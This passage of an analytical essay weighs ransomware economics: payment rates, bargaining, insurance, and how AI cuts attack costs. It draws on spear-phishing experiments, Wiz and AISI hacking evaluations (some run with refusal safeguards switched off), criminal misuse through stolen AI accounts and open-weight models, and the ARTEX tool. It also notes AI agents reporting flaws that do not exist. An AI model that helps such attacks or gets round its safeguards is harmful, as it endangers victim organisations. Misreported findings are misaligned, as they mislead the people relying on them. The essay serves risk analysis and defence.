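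The scale of the attacks may have lowered the payment rate. A company named alongside 2,000 others has less to hide than one attackers singled out, and its lawyers can watch what happens to the rest. If so, cheap mass attacks partly undermine themselves, because victims learn from earlier campaigns to refuse payment. Copycats have also struggled to get paid. Coveware says payments were rare after the thefts from customers of the data company Snowflake in 2024 and after a series of attacks on customer databases in 2025.

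### Why pressure costs money

CL0P's victims could carry on working, so the group could only demand payment for keeping their stolen data private. Stopping a victim's business gives it a much stronger reason to pay, but takes much more effort.

In 2023 Coveware ranked five kinds of extortion by the harm they do and the profit an attacker can expect. The lowest rank goes to fake incidents, in which criminals who have stolen nothing ask for $1,000 to $5,000 and hope nobody checks. Hardly anyone pays, but the attempts cost so little that they still make money. Automated attacks that encrypt storage devices rank somewhat higher. The criminals usually set a low fixed price and refuse to bargain, because negotiators would cost too much. Encryption of a whole network ranks highest. It takes skilled people who could earn money elsewhere, and they have to split the ransom.

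If Coveware is right that harm rises with effort, then q and v depend partly on what the attacker spends. The previous section cut the attack cost from $5,000 to $50 but held the payment rate at 25%. A real crew that cut its spending that much might carry out shallower attacks, and fewer victims might pay.

Bargaining takes effort as well. In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) studied 481 attacks on organisations, mostly Dutch, from 2019 to 2022, and 237 negotiation transcripts from around the world. Tom Meurs works for the Dutch police, which supplied much of the data. In the paper's model, negotiating uses up time and expertise and keeps the attacker from other victims, so a rational attacker offers a fixed price to anyone whose likely payment is too small to justify it.

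Victims paid low fixed prices less often than the larger sums reached through bargaining. Payment was especially rare when the fixed price was under €10,000. In the transcripts, victims paid more often when the conversation was longer.

| Messages exchanged | Negotiations | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 43 | 0% |
| 11–25 | 44 | 5% |
| 26–50 | 65 | 20% |
| 51–100 | 63 | 44% |
| Over 100 | 22 | 45% |

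Much of this pattern would appear even if the attackers' messages persuaded nobody, because victims who intend to pay keep talking and those who don't soon stop replying. In the Dutch cases, negotiations that took more days were less likely to end in payment. Still, criminals chose to move from fixed prices to bargaining with richer victims, which is slower work, presumably because they found it paid better. Until about 2016 most ransomware had a fixed price, and one study that Meurs and colleagues cite traced about $16 million to 19,750 likely victims of ten early programs, an average of less than $1,000 each.

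### Large firms or many firms

Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) argued that falling payment rates would push ransomware gangs towards large companies. Early gangs wrote their own software, did their own negotiating and had few overheads. Later groups paid for access, data storage, leak sites and even call centres to harass victims, while affiliates demanded a bigger cut. As fewer victims paid, margins shrank. Coveware expected gangs to choose victims more carefully and spend more to reach those that could pay a large ransom. One sign was that the Medusa group, which usually took whatever victims it could get, offered a BBC employee 15% of any ransom in return for access.

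According to the same report, the Akira group did well by doing the opposite. It attacked as many organisations as it could, whatever their size, made modest demands, and collected from a higher share of victims than average. Akira accounted for 34% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2025. Gangs that pursued only large companies spent far more on each attack and got paid less often.

An invented example shows how the two methods compare. Suppose attacking a mid-market company takes a crew a week and $5,000, and 30% of such victims pay $140,000. The expected profit is $37,000 a week, or $111,000 over three weeks. Attacking a large company takes three weeks and $50,000, and 10% of such victims pay $1 million, so the expected profit is $50,000 over the same period. If both payment rates halved, the expected profit over three weeks would fall to $48,000 for mid-market companies and to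 zero for a large one.

So a general fall in payment rates hurts the expensive method more. Coveware's prediction follows only if payment rates fall faster among smaller victims than among large ones. In this example, the mid-market rate would have to fall to about 15% while the large-company rate stayed at 10%. But Coveware reported that large companies were increasingly refusing to pay that quarter, while mid-market firms were relatively likely to pay. It conceded that attackers who invest more to reach large organisations can't count on a return.

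Akira's success was also fragile. Its record numbers in July and August 2025 came from a single flaw, and its share of cases had dropped to 9% by the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it was no longer among the leading groups.

Silent Ransom Group, also known as Luna Moth, puts a lot of effort into each victim. It targets law firms, studies individual partners and approaches each one separately, sometimes by sending people to the office. It has largely given up encryption, which saves a lot of skilled work, and puts that labour into choosing and deceiving victims instead. Law firms hold their clients' secrets, so silence is worth more to them than to most of CL0P's victims.

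A few of them paid large ransoms. In the second quarter of 2026 the average ransom among Coveware's clients nearly tripled to $1.88 million, and Veeam named this campaign as a main cause. But the median was $150,000, and only 15% of victims of data theft alone paid anything. Neither company gives a payment rate for the law firms, so it isn't clear whether the extra effort got more firms to pay or helped the attackers find victims who could pay more.

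The campaign also shows that selling secrecy can be a fragile business. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that a leak of the group's internal chats identified several victims who had paid to keep their attacks secret. Coveware forecasts that the group and its imitators will reach most of the Am Law 100, the hundred US law firms with the highest revenue. But it thinks some gangs may go back to less volatile methods, because nearly 80% of data-theft cases now end without a payment.

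Gangs face some threats whatever their method. Coveware's *The organizational structure of ransomware threat actor groups is evolving* (2025) describes several, including arrests, sanctions, and police action against the hosting companies and money launderers that gangs rely on. Sanctions are especially damaging because a victim that pays a sanctioned group may break the law, and the group can lose its income and its affiliates together. At the end of 2024, the leaders of Hunters International told their affiliates that they were closing. They called ransomware "unpromising, low-converting, and extremely risky", complaints about profit and risk rather than about breaking in.

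### What insurance does to the ransom

Insurance gives victims access to money they wouldn't otherwise have, so it could raise the share of victims who pay, the amount they pay, or both. An earlier paper by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, *Ransomware Economics*, separated the two effects using Dutch police records and the files of an incident-response company, which victims hire to investigate attacks and recover from them.

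In the raw figures, 44% of insured victims paid and 24% of uninsured ones. The average payment was about €708,000 with insurance and €133,000 without. Insured companies differ in other ways, though, so the researchers fitted a two-step model to 382 attacks. One step estimated whether a victim paid and the other how much. After allowing for revenue, backups, data theft and the use of a response company, insurance made no detectable difference to whether victims paid. Those who did pay handed over about 2.8 times as much. (The results section puts it at 2.7.)

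The 2025 paper again found that insurance didn't predict payment, and also that attackers gave insured victims smaller discounts. It suggests that a company insured for lost income as well as the ransom can afford either to pay or to hold out, and that these two effects roughly cancel. These are statistical associations, so insurance may not be the cause. Companies that depend more on their computers may be more likely to buy insurance and also pay larger ransoms.

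Edward and Anna Cartwright, economists who worked on both papers, reported with colleagues in *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (2023) that people in the field similarly disagreed about whether insured victims are more or less likely to pay. In their model, either can be true, depending on how badly the attack disrupts the business and whether the criminals took sensitive data.

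Attackers care about insurance. Angelo Martino's accomplices used his clients' policy limits against those clients, and an operator of the REvil group told an interviewer in 2021 that insured victims were "one of the tastiest morsels". TechRadar's *Ransomware operators are demanding more if they detect cyber-insurance*, a news report on Meurs's research, says looking for a policy is one of the first things attackers do once inside. It also says attackers who find one demand 2.8 times as much, but in *Ransomware Economics* that multiple applies to what victims paid.

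Even if gangs want insured victims, they may not be able to identify them. MacColl and colleagues concluded that gangs' methods of getting access are mostly opportunistic. Brokers who sell access usually advertise the victim's country, industry, revenue and number of devices, and the researchers found only one listing that mentioned insurance. They accepted that gangs use stolen policies as leverage, but thought the claim that gangs deliberately target insured organisations was overstated.

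Attackers who learn whether a victim is insured only after breaking in have to choose targets by the average payment they expect. If an insured victim pays 2.8 times what it would otherwise have paid, insurance raises that average in proportion to the share of victims who have it. Using Swiss Re's estimates of take-up, the average rises 9–18% among organisations with under $10 million in revenue and slightly more than doubles among those with over $1 billion. Insurance therefore currently makes large companies more attractive targets but has little effect on the appeal of small ones. That would change if small firms bought much more cover, or if criminals could easily find out who had it.

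Insurers also help reduce payments, because they became stricter about security after several years of heavy ransomware losses. Of the security measures, backups have the clearest effect on whether victims pay. Among the Dutch victims, 11% of those with fully recoverable backups paid, compared with 27% of those with no backups and 58% of those whose backups failed. A University of Twente summary of Meurs's doctoral research says that organisations with recoverable backups are 27 times less likely to pay. That figure matches the model's estimate of the change in the odds of paying after adjusting for other factors, and the difference in the raw rates is much smaller.

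These numbers allow a rough check on whether an insurer helps criminals more than it hinders them. If its customers pay ransoms 2.8 times as large, it has to cut their payment rate by about 64% to leave the criminals no better off. The raw payment rate is 59% lower for victims with fully recoverable backups than for those with none. An insurer that required working backups and checked them would therefore come close to offsetting the larger ransoms. Relying on customers to report their own backups on a form would not be enough, because victims whose backups failed had the highest payment rate of all.

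Critics say insurers tell victims to pay because a ransom costs less than a long outage. Their best-known case is Lake City, Florida, whose spokesperson said in 2019 that the insurance company had made the decision to pay. A person directly involved told MacColl and colleagues that the insurer had attended no decision-making meetings and that the spokesperson had confused the insurer with the city's lawyer. Almost everyone the researchers interviewed said insurers don't advise victims either way. Insurers do supply specialists who can look for alternatives to paying, and cover for lost income gives victims time to try them. A director of a recovery firm said a delay of even a few days makes payment less likely.

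Insurers had much less control over whether victims paid than they could have had. Many said they approved ransoms only as a last resort, but few policies defined "last resort", and one US broker had never seen an insurer overrule a customer that wanted to pay. The response firms that insurers supply often advised against paying for stolen data, although some lawyers, worried about lawsuits, encouraged payment. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* contrasts this with kidnap insurance, where insurers keep ransoms down by taking control of the negotiations. Meurs and colleagues suggest milder steps, such as a lower limit for ransoms than for lost income, or a rule that the victim pays part of any ransom. Either would reduce v without leaving an unprepared company to fail.

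### Would AI also make collecting cheaper?

The argument is much weaker if AI lowers h as well as c. No good public measurements of h exist, with or without AI, so its parts need to be considered separately.

Negotiation looks the easiest to automate, since it happens in writing and follows a fairly standard pattern. In *Ransomware Economics*, negotiations in which the victim took part lasted about 111 hours on average. Much of that was presumably waiting, which takes software no effort. If software could negotiate, gangs would no longer have a reason to quote small victims a fixed price and ignore their messages. Some victims who now don't pay would then do so. We can't determine how many from the transcripts, because they don't separate victims whom the attackers persuaded from those who had already decided to pay.

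AI could also help a crew judge what each victim can pay. Meurs and colleagues found no sign that attackers were more willing to negotiate with high-revenue victims, possibly because they didn't know the revenue until talks began. AI that read the stolen files would find the accounts, the insurance policy and the most embarrassing documents in minutes. Coveware also blames a shortage of skilled developers for decryption tools that work badly, which gives victims another reason to refuse to pay. AI that writes good code might fix those tools.

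The more serious objection to this view is that AI could take over the work that pressures victims to pay. Crews now choose between many shallow attacks and a few damaging ones because damage takes skilled labour. If AI agents could disrupt a whole network for a few dollars, crews could put heavy pressure on many victims at once, and CL0P's record would be a poor guide to future attacks.

Laundering and the risk of arrest are harder to automate away. Attackers still have to turn cryptocurrency into spendable money through services that police watch and sometimes shut down. Coveware observed that groups that scaled up their attacks also left more traces for investigators. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attackers harder to identify, which would lower this part of h, but a crew with 1,000 victims still has to collect from the ones that pay.

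Suppose AI cut the labour cost h from $2,000 to $500, with the attack cost at $50. If a quarter of victims still paid, the smallest worthwhile payment would fall from $12,000 to $6,000. If only 12.5% paid, the minimum would return to $12,000, and at 10% it would rise to $15,000. An ordinary decline in the share of victims who pay can therefore cancel out a large saving on labour.

Criminals could also stop depending on that willingness. Coveware expects some groups to look for ways to make money from network access without extorting the network's owner. Criminals can sell stolen payment details or trade secrets without the victim's consent, so q drops out of the rule for that kind of crime.

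Cheap tools may even make extortion victims harder to persuade to pay. The tools let one person do what used to take a group, but an unknown extortionist has no record of handing over working keys. Response firms track which gangs do so, and MacColl and colleagues found that victims are less willing to pay the unreliable ones. Many criminals have already left the big groups. In the third quarter of 2026 no group accounted for more than 6% of Coveware's cases, whereas Akira had 34% a year earlier.

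## How far the cost of an attack has fallen

Both arguments depend on how much the cost of an attack has fallen, which researchers have measured far better for some parts of an attack than for others. An extortionist has to research a target, usually deceive someone there or find a flaw, get in, move through the network to the valuable systems, and get paid. Most published figures cover the middle steps. Most also include only the fee for running an AI system on the task, not the attackers' own time.

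### Research and deception

Writing personalised messages was the first part of an attack to become almost free. In *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, Julian Hazell (2023) used two OpenAI models to write a separate email to each of more than 600 British members of parliament, at a fraction of a cent per email. He didn't send the emails, so he didn't measure whether anyone would fall for them.

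In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested that on 101 volunteers. Their system looked up public information about each person, found accurate and useful material in 88% of cases, and wrote an email based on it. The link drew clicks from 54% of recipients, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts and 12% for generic emails. Personalising the message multiplied the click rate by 4.5, the same factor as in the older experiment that Herley cited. The system matched the experts' click rate without their labour.

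Cheaper personalisation barely helps spammers, who earn too little per message to cover even a hundredth of a cent for it. For a crew hoping for a five-figure ransom, 1,000 personalised emails at a cent each cost $10, a negligible expense.

### Breaking in

The most quoted price comparison comes from *AI Agents vs Humans*, a test that the security company Wiz ran with Irregular, a lab that measures AI models' hacking skills. The two companies built ten practice websites, each with a weakness modelled on a real incident, and had an experienced human tester solve them first to check they were fair. Three AI models from 2025 then tried to retrieve hidden text from each site as proof of success. All three models solved the same nine sites. Including failed runs, six of the nine cost under $1 per success and the other three cost between $1 and $10.

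The nine successes therefore cost $36 at most. Goldman (2026), in *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, compared a total of under $50 with close to $100,000 for human researchers. The two numbers measure different things, although together they suggest a 2,000-fold fall in cost. The human figure comes from bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The bounties Wiz lists add up to $92,300, including $12,000 for the one challenge that the models failed.

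A bounty reflects what a flaw is worth to the company, and it also has to pay the researcher for all the searches that found nothing. In *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) puts the rate for an experienced UK tester at $125–190 an hour. At those rates, $92,300 would buy roughly 490 to 740 hours, far more than anyone should need for ten practice websites.

The models also had clear targets. When Wiz gave them the whole domain and let them choose where to look, they solved fewer challenges and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. In a real incident Wiz was investigating, an AI agent took about 500 actions over about an hour and found nothing, while a human investigator found the cause in about five minutes. This is only one case, and the models are now more than a year old.

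Wiz acknowledges that its prices exclude the cost of building the agent, adapting it to a particular target and paying someone to run it. Building the agent is a fixed cost, but the other two recur with each victim, so they belong in the cost of an attack. Either could easily exceed $10.

Newer models fail less often, which lowers the cost of each success even if an attempt costs the same. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. The rates for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were 14%, 15% and 17%. If an attempt cost the same with both models, a success with Astra would cost about 22% as much on the easy challenges and about half as much on the medium and hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

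The price criminals pay for access to a network also indicates what a break-in costs. Access brokers charge an average of $439 a network, which covers their failed attempts, risk and profit. If AI had made it possible to break into ordinary companies for a few dollars, competition between brokers should eventually push that price down. But the price also depends on what buyers expect to earn, so it could take a while to fall even if the brokers' costs collapsed.

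### Moving through the network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for AI systems to attack. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these attacks, which took 32 steps against a weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Bowley roughly estimated that each success cost $2,900–3,500, more than the $1,750–2,625 for a human expert, who would need about 14 hours.

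By December the position had reversed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a harder network, with stronger security and no planted way through. AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps and expected it to last much longer than it did. Constantin (2026) reports the costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

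| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At Bowley's rates, $168 buys about an hour of a human expert's time. The cost of a success had fallen by a factor of about 17 to 21 from his estimate for April, even though the network was harder.

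Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test was easier than a real criminal attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse hacking tasks. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the result can't show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access once someone noticed. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network.

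The $168 therefore mostly covers moving through a network rather than breaking into it. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version. Other features could have made the task harder than a real attack. The models had no internet access, and the network had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to navigate. AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

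The $168 figure is still useful as a rough price for one part of the work. The crew in the earlier example paid $440 for access to each victim and put in $1,960 worth of its own time. If the model did all of the crew's work for $168, the cost of an attack would fall from $2,400 to $608. That is about a fourfold fall, much smaller than the hundredfold fall that made so many small organisations worth attacking, and buying access would become the largest cost.

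### Who can buy at these prices

An ordinary customer can't simply request the $168 attack, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on hacking and extra vetting for users who want fewer restrictions. Criminals can look for ways around those controls or use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision.

AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so with the same lag, criminals would have a comparable open model between about March and June 2027. AISI cautioned that its finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the recent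 jumps that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Attacks also require less skill than they used to. An earlier RAND trial had found that people who used AI for hacking tasks generally struggled, and that AI gave them no statistically significant help. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI agents had made hacking abilities much more widely available, including to people without expertise. This reduces the fixed cost of becoming an attacker more than the cost of attacking one more victim. It still matters for small organisations, because more crews compete for the large ones.

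### From cheaper attacks to more attacks

A fall in the cost of an attack doesn't by itself determine how many attacks there will be. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to work out the connection for nine kinds of attack. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. Multiplying the first two gives the volume of attacks, and multiplying all four gives the expected damage per year. If all four rose by half, volume would be 2.25 times as high and damage about five times as high.

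The study began with a baseline in which attackers use little or no AI, drawn from incident data and past cases. It then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two tests of hacking skill. For one kind of attack, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the rest, AI models simulated the experts. A computer then drew thousands of combinations from the ranges of answers to produce a range of possible damage.

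The AI systems available at the time raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine cases. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, so AI seemed to increase both the number and the quality of attacks. But the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about the chance of success, so the volume of attacks is among the method's least certain estimates. The AI stand-ins also often predicted smaller increases than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

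They also distinguish volume from what they call target uplift, the ability to attack larger, richer and better defended victims. One can rise while the other falls. An attacker who uses better tools to spend a month inside one large company, instead of trying ten small ones, launches fewer attacks but may do more damage. Cheaper attacks could therefore lead some criminals to attack bigger victims.

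### What criminals have done with it

Evidence from real attacks is less systematic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 that used its Claude models for crime, espionage and other abuses. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so they help show what attackers can do but are poor evidence of what most attackers do.

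Some of the clearest cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft extortion collective. One used a single stolen credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, then collected login data for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, an average of less than an hour each. AI agents did nearly all of that work. The affiliates also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and put it on a public website to pressure the company into paying a ransom.

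CL0P's campaigns had already made attacks through shared software cheap per victim, so the 200 customers are weak evidence of what AI added. The speed and the small amount of human labour are stronger evidence. But people still chose the targets and went through the stolen data, and a crew that attacks hundreds of companies needs time for both.

The model itself may cost a criminal nothing. One attacker spent about three weeks attacking other organisations through an AI account stolen from a victim, so somebody else paid for the computing. *AI misuse cases give cyber underwriters a pricing problem* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a hacktivist, or politically motivated attacker, also used stolen accounts and broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. That is a success rate of at least one in three, whereas the earlier examples assumed one in 20. The rate may be higher than a typical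 criminal's, because an activist who wants attention can choose easy targets without caring whether they could pay, and Anthropic would be less likely to feature someone who had failed against all 42.

Rosanes takes the cases as evidence that attackers' costs are falling, and they do support that for labour. But much criminal use of AI seems to go into preparing attacks, and the tools made at that stage are a fixed cost. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

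Criminals have adopted ARTEX, a free, open-source program that uses AI to test a network's defences by attacking it. The FBI's November alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), dates its criminal use to at least August 2026. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In another campaign, attackers who had compromised customers of a cloud backup service tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 other organisations. The developer withdrew the code in October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

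Researchers had counted over 1,600 exposed ARTEX control panels by early November. Some may belong to security staff, who can use the program legitimately, and the FBI expects many more installations to be hidden. The 2,250 organisations faced attempted attacks, some of which may have failed.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), issued on 5 December, describes ARTEX as one example of a wider shift to largely automated attacks. ("Super Intelligence" is the term a presidential order tells US agencies to use for AI.) The warning reports campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI named no victims and announced no arrests, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to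 "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools. The two sources are good evidence that criminals have taken up automation within months of its appearing, but they don't give the cost of an attack or the number of victims who paid.

### Why a cheap break-in isn't a cheap ransom

Success in the Wiz test meant retrieving a piece of text, and in the AISI test it meant compromising a network, but an extortionist succeeds only when a victim pays. Security staff may remove him from a network before he finishes, and most of the other victims will refuse to pay. He also gets no signal that he has found what he was looking for. Wiz found that without such a signal, AI agents reported flaws that didn't exist and exaggerated minor ones, so someone has to sort valuable stolen files from worthless ones.

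The cost per paid extortion would show how far the cost of an attack has fallen. It is everything a crew spends on its targets over some period, excluding fixed costs but including failed break-ins and victims who refuse to pay, divided by the number who pay.

This example shows how far the cost of an attack can differ from the laboratory prices. Suppose a crew buys access for $440 a network, and one attempt in four yields data worth a ransom. Suppose each success then costs $2,000 to handle, the same invented figure as before, and 15% of victims pay, the rate Coveware reported for data theft alone in the second quarter of 2026.

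| Cost of working through each network | Attack cost | Cost per paid extortion |
|---|---|---|
| $1,960 of the crew's time | $2,400 | $77,300 |
| $168, AISI's median | $608 | $29,500 |
| Nothing | $440 | $25,100 |

Using the model for this work cuts the cost of that stage by 91% and the cost per paid extortion by 62%. After that, making the model free saves only another 15%. If AI also broke in for $10, so the crew didn't have to buy access, the figure in the middle row would drop to about $18,100. Attacking a firm able to pay $20,000 would then be barely profitable, when before it was far from profitable. If only 2.5% of victims paid, as in the MOVEit campaign, the same crew would need about $108,500 from each paying victim to break even.

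Nobody has published how much attackers spend per paid extortion, partly because different people have the data on spending and on payments. An AI company can add up what a banned account spent on its models, but seldom learns whether a victim paid. Negotiators know which victims paid, but not what the attackers spent on those who didn't. Police who seize a gang's accounts might be able to work out both spending and payments.

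## Which organisations are attacked and which of them pay

The two arguments about targeting lead to different predictions. If cheap attacks make small organisations worth attacking, criminals should be attacking many more of them, and the typical ransom should be falling. If getting paid is the main obstacle, the number of victims should grow while criminals' total income barely changes, because most of the new victims refuse to pay.

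Both predictions are hard to test, because every available dataset misses some victims and small organisations are the likeliest to be missing.

| Source of figures | Whom it covers | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs' leak sites | Organisations that a gang has named in public | Many that paid, and victims of criminals who run no site |
| Blockchain tracing | Victims who paid into a wallet that investigators have linked to ransomware | Victims who paid into other wallets or refused |
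| Reports from US financial firms | Payments that a firm noticed and reported | Nearly all victims who refused |
| Negotiators' cases | Organisations that hired that negotiator | Organisations that dealt with the criminals alone |
| Surveys of victims | Organisations of the sizes that the survey includes | Often the smallest firms |
| Insurance claims | Policyholders | The uninsured, including most small firms |

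### What leak sites count

Most headline figures come from leak sites, where gangs name their victims and publish stolen files. Three counts of victims for the third quarter of 2026 were all records. The research site Comparitech counted 2,627 (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*), the security company GuidePoint counted 2,760 (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*), and Check Point, another security company, counted 2,830 (Davison, 2026, *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*). The similarity of these counts is limited evidence that they are accurate, because the researchers read many of the same sites and so share the same errors.

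Gangs often remove victims who pay from their leak sites, so the number of listed victims rises when fewer pay, even if the number of attacks stays the same. Suppose gangs attack 10,000 organisations a year and name everyone who refuses to pay. The sites list 6,500 names if 35% pay and 8,000, or 23% more, if 20% pay. Among Coveware's clients, 35% was the top of the earlier range and 20% was the rate in late 2025.

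The actual increase was much larger. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026) reports that claimed victims rose 50% in 2025. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, took the count from eCrime.ch, which monitors criminal groups. Even if refusals to pay had added 23% to the count, attacks would still have risen by about 22%.

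Some of the claims are false, though. Arete, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, told Chainalysis that several gangs reposted old victims in 2025 or copied names from other gangs' sites. Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* could confirm only 23 of the 353 attacks that the Qilin gang claimed in the first quarter of 2026, and 20 of the 202 claimed by a gang called The Gentlemen. Most of the rest may still be real, because victims seldom disclose attacks. BlackFog (2026), which sells protection against data theft, estimated that only one attack in nine becomes public.

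A single campaign can also distort a quarter's figures. GuidePoint Security's count jumped from 1,577 to 2,063 in early 2025 and then fell back to 1,591. Its *Q3 2025 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2025) attributes the jump mainly to CL0P's mass attacks.

If small firms pay ransoms more readily than large ones, which would make them attractive targets, leak sites understate their share of attacks, because the sites list only victims that haven't paid. Suppose gangs extort 100 small firms and 100 large ones, and 40% of the small firms pay but only 15% of the large ones do. The sites then list 60 small firms and 85 large ones, so small firms make up half of the victims but 41% of the names.

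### How much criminals collect

Chainalysis estimated that ransomware payments fell 8% in 2025, from $892 million to about $820 million. It tracks payments through wallet addresses gathered from ransom notes, dark web posts and response firms, according to SANS, a security training organisation. It keeps finding more addresses, so its first estimate for any year is too low. It first estimated the 2024 total at $813 million and later raised it to $892 million, and it expects the 2025 total to reach or pass $900 million. The first estimate for 2025 is about 1% higher than the first estimate for 2024.

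Criminals therefore earned about the same as the year before from 50% more claimed victims, or about a third less for each. This is roughly what people who stress how hard it is to get paid would predict.

Chainalysis put the ransomware payment rate at a record low of 28%. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives earlier rates of 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023 and 63.8% in 2024, though TechRadar gives 62.8% for 2024. The earlier rates are hard to believe as a share of all victims, since Coveware's clients had been paying 25–35% of the time.

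Chainalysis doesn't give a formula for its payment rate. It may divide the payments it has traced by the number of victims that gangs claim, which would make the rate too high when payers never appear on leak sites and too low when gangs pad their lists. If it does, about a third fewer victims paid in 2025, and the average payment rose by about 40%. The fall in the payment rate is more reliable than either number, because Coveware's rate also fell, to about 20% at the end of 2025.

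The official US record, kept by FinCEN, goes back further:

| Year of incident | Incidents | Total payments | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,206 | about $620 million | $124,097 |
| 2023 | 1,512 | about $1.1 billion | $175,000 |
| 2024 | 1,476 | about $734 million | $155,257 |

The 2022 total is calculated from FinCEN's statement that payments rose 77% in 2023. The three totals add up to about $2.45 billion, but FinCEN puts the total for the period only at more than $2.1 billion, so the three figures are approximate.

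In 2024 the number of incidents fell by only 2%, but payments fell by a third as the largest ransoms became rarer. FinCEN links the decline to US action against ALPHV BlackCat in December 2023 and the US and British operation against LockBit two months later. Over the three years, ALPHV received about $395 million from 353 incidents, an average of $1.1 million each. Akira received about $121 million from 376 incidents, an average of $320,000 each.

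FinCEN's total for ransom payments in 2024 is 82% of Chainalysis's worldwide figure for that year, yet only about 42% of the victims on leak sites in late 2026 were American. American victims may pay more, but FinCEN's total is also probably too high, because its reports include attempted payments and can overlap, and Chainalysis's is probably too low, because it misses wallets it hasn't identified.

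### Why the median payments disagree

Chainalysis's median ransom payment for 2025 was $59,556, while Coveware's was $325,000 for the last quarter of that year. Both can be right because they cover different victims. Coveware's figure comes from organisations that hired a negotiator. These are usually large enough to face a substantial demand, and an insurer may be paying the fee. Chainalysis traces payments on the blockchain, so its figure also includes small payments from victims who hired nobody.

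Suppose 100 victims pay in a year. Of these, 55 are small firms that pay $5,000 each, 20 are mid-sized firms that pay $60,000 each and 25 are larger firms that pay $325,000 each. The median payment is $5,000, but a negotiator who works only for the larger firms sees a median of $325,000.

The next year, 20 of the small firms refuse to pay and everyone else pays the same as before. The median of the remaining 80 payments is $60,000, twelve times the previous year's, even though the attackers' total income falls by 1%.

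Something similar may explain why Chainalysis's median payment jumped from $12,738 in 2024. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* attributes the jump to gangs focusing on larger victims. But Corsin Camichel, founder of eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis he saw fewer large intrusions and more attacks on small and medium-sized firms, because attackers assume "smaller victims pay faster". Both accounts could be true if gangs attacked more small firms and fewer of those firms paid.

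The median ransom payment rose nearly fivefold. It should have fallen if many small victims had been paying, so the rise is the best evidence that cheap attacks on small firms weren't bringing in much money in 2025. The mix of gangs could also have contributed to the rise, since ransom sizes differ widely between them. FinCEN's median was $32,500 for the Phobos group and $350,000 for Black Basta.

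### Whether victims are getting smaller

Black Kite, a company that assesses cyber risk, studied 13,336 ransomware incidents in North America and Europe between January 2023 and June 2026. It included only victims whose revenue it could verify. Mid-market organisations were the victims in 73% of these incidents, and their share stayed between 72% and 75% in every year, including the first half of 2026.

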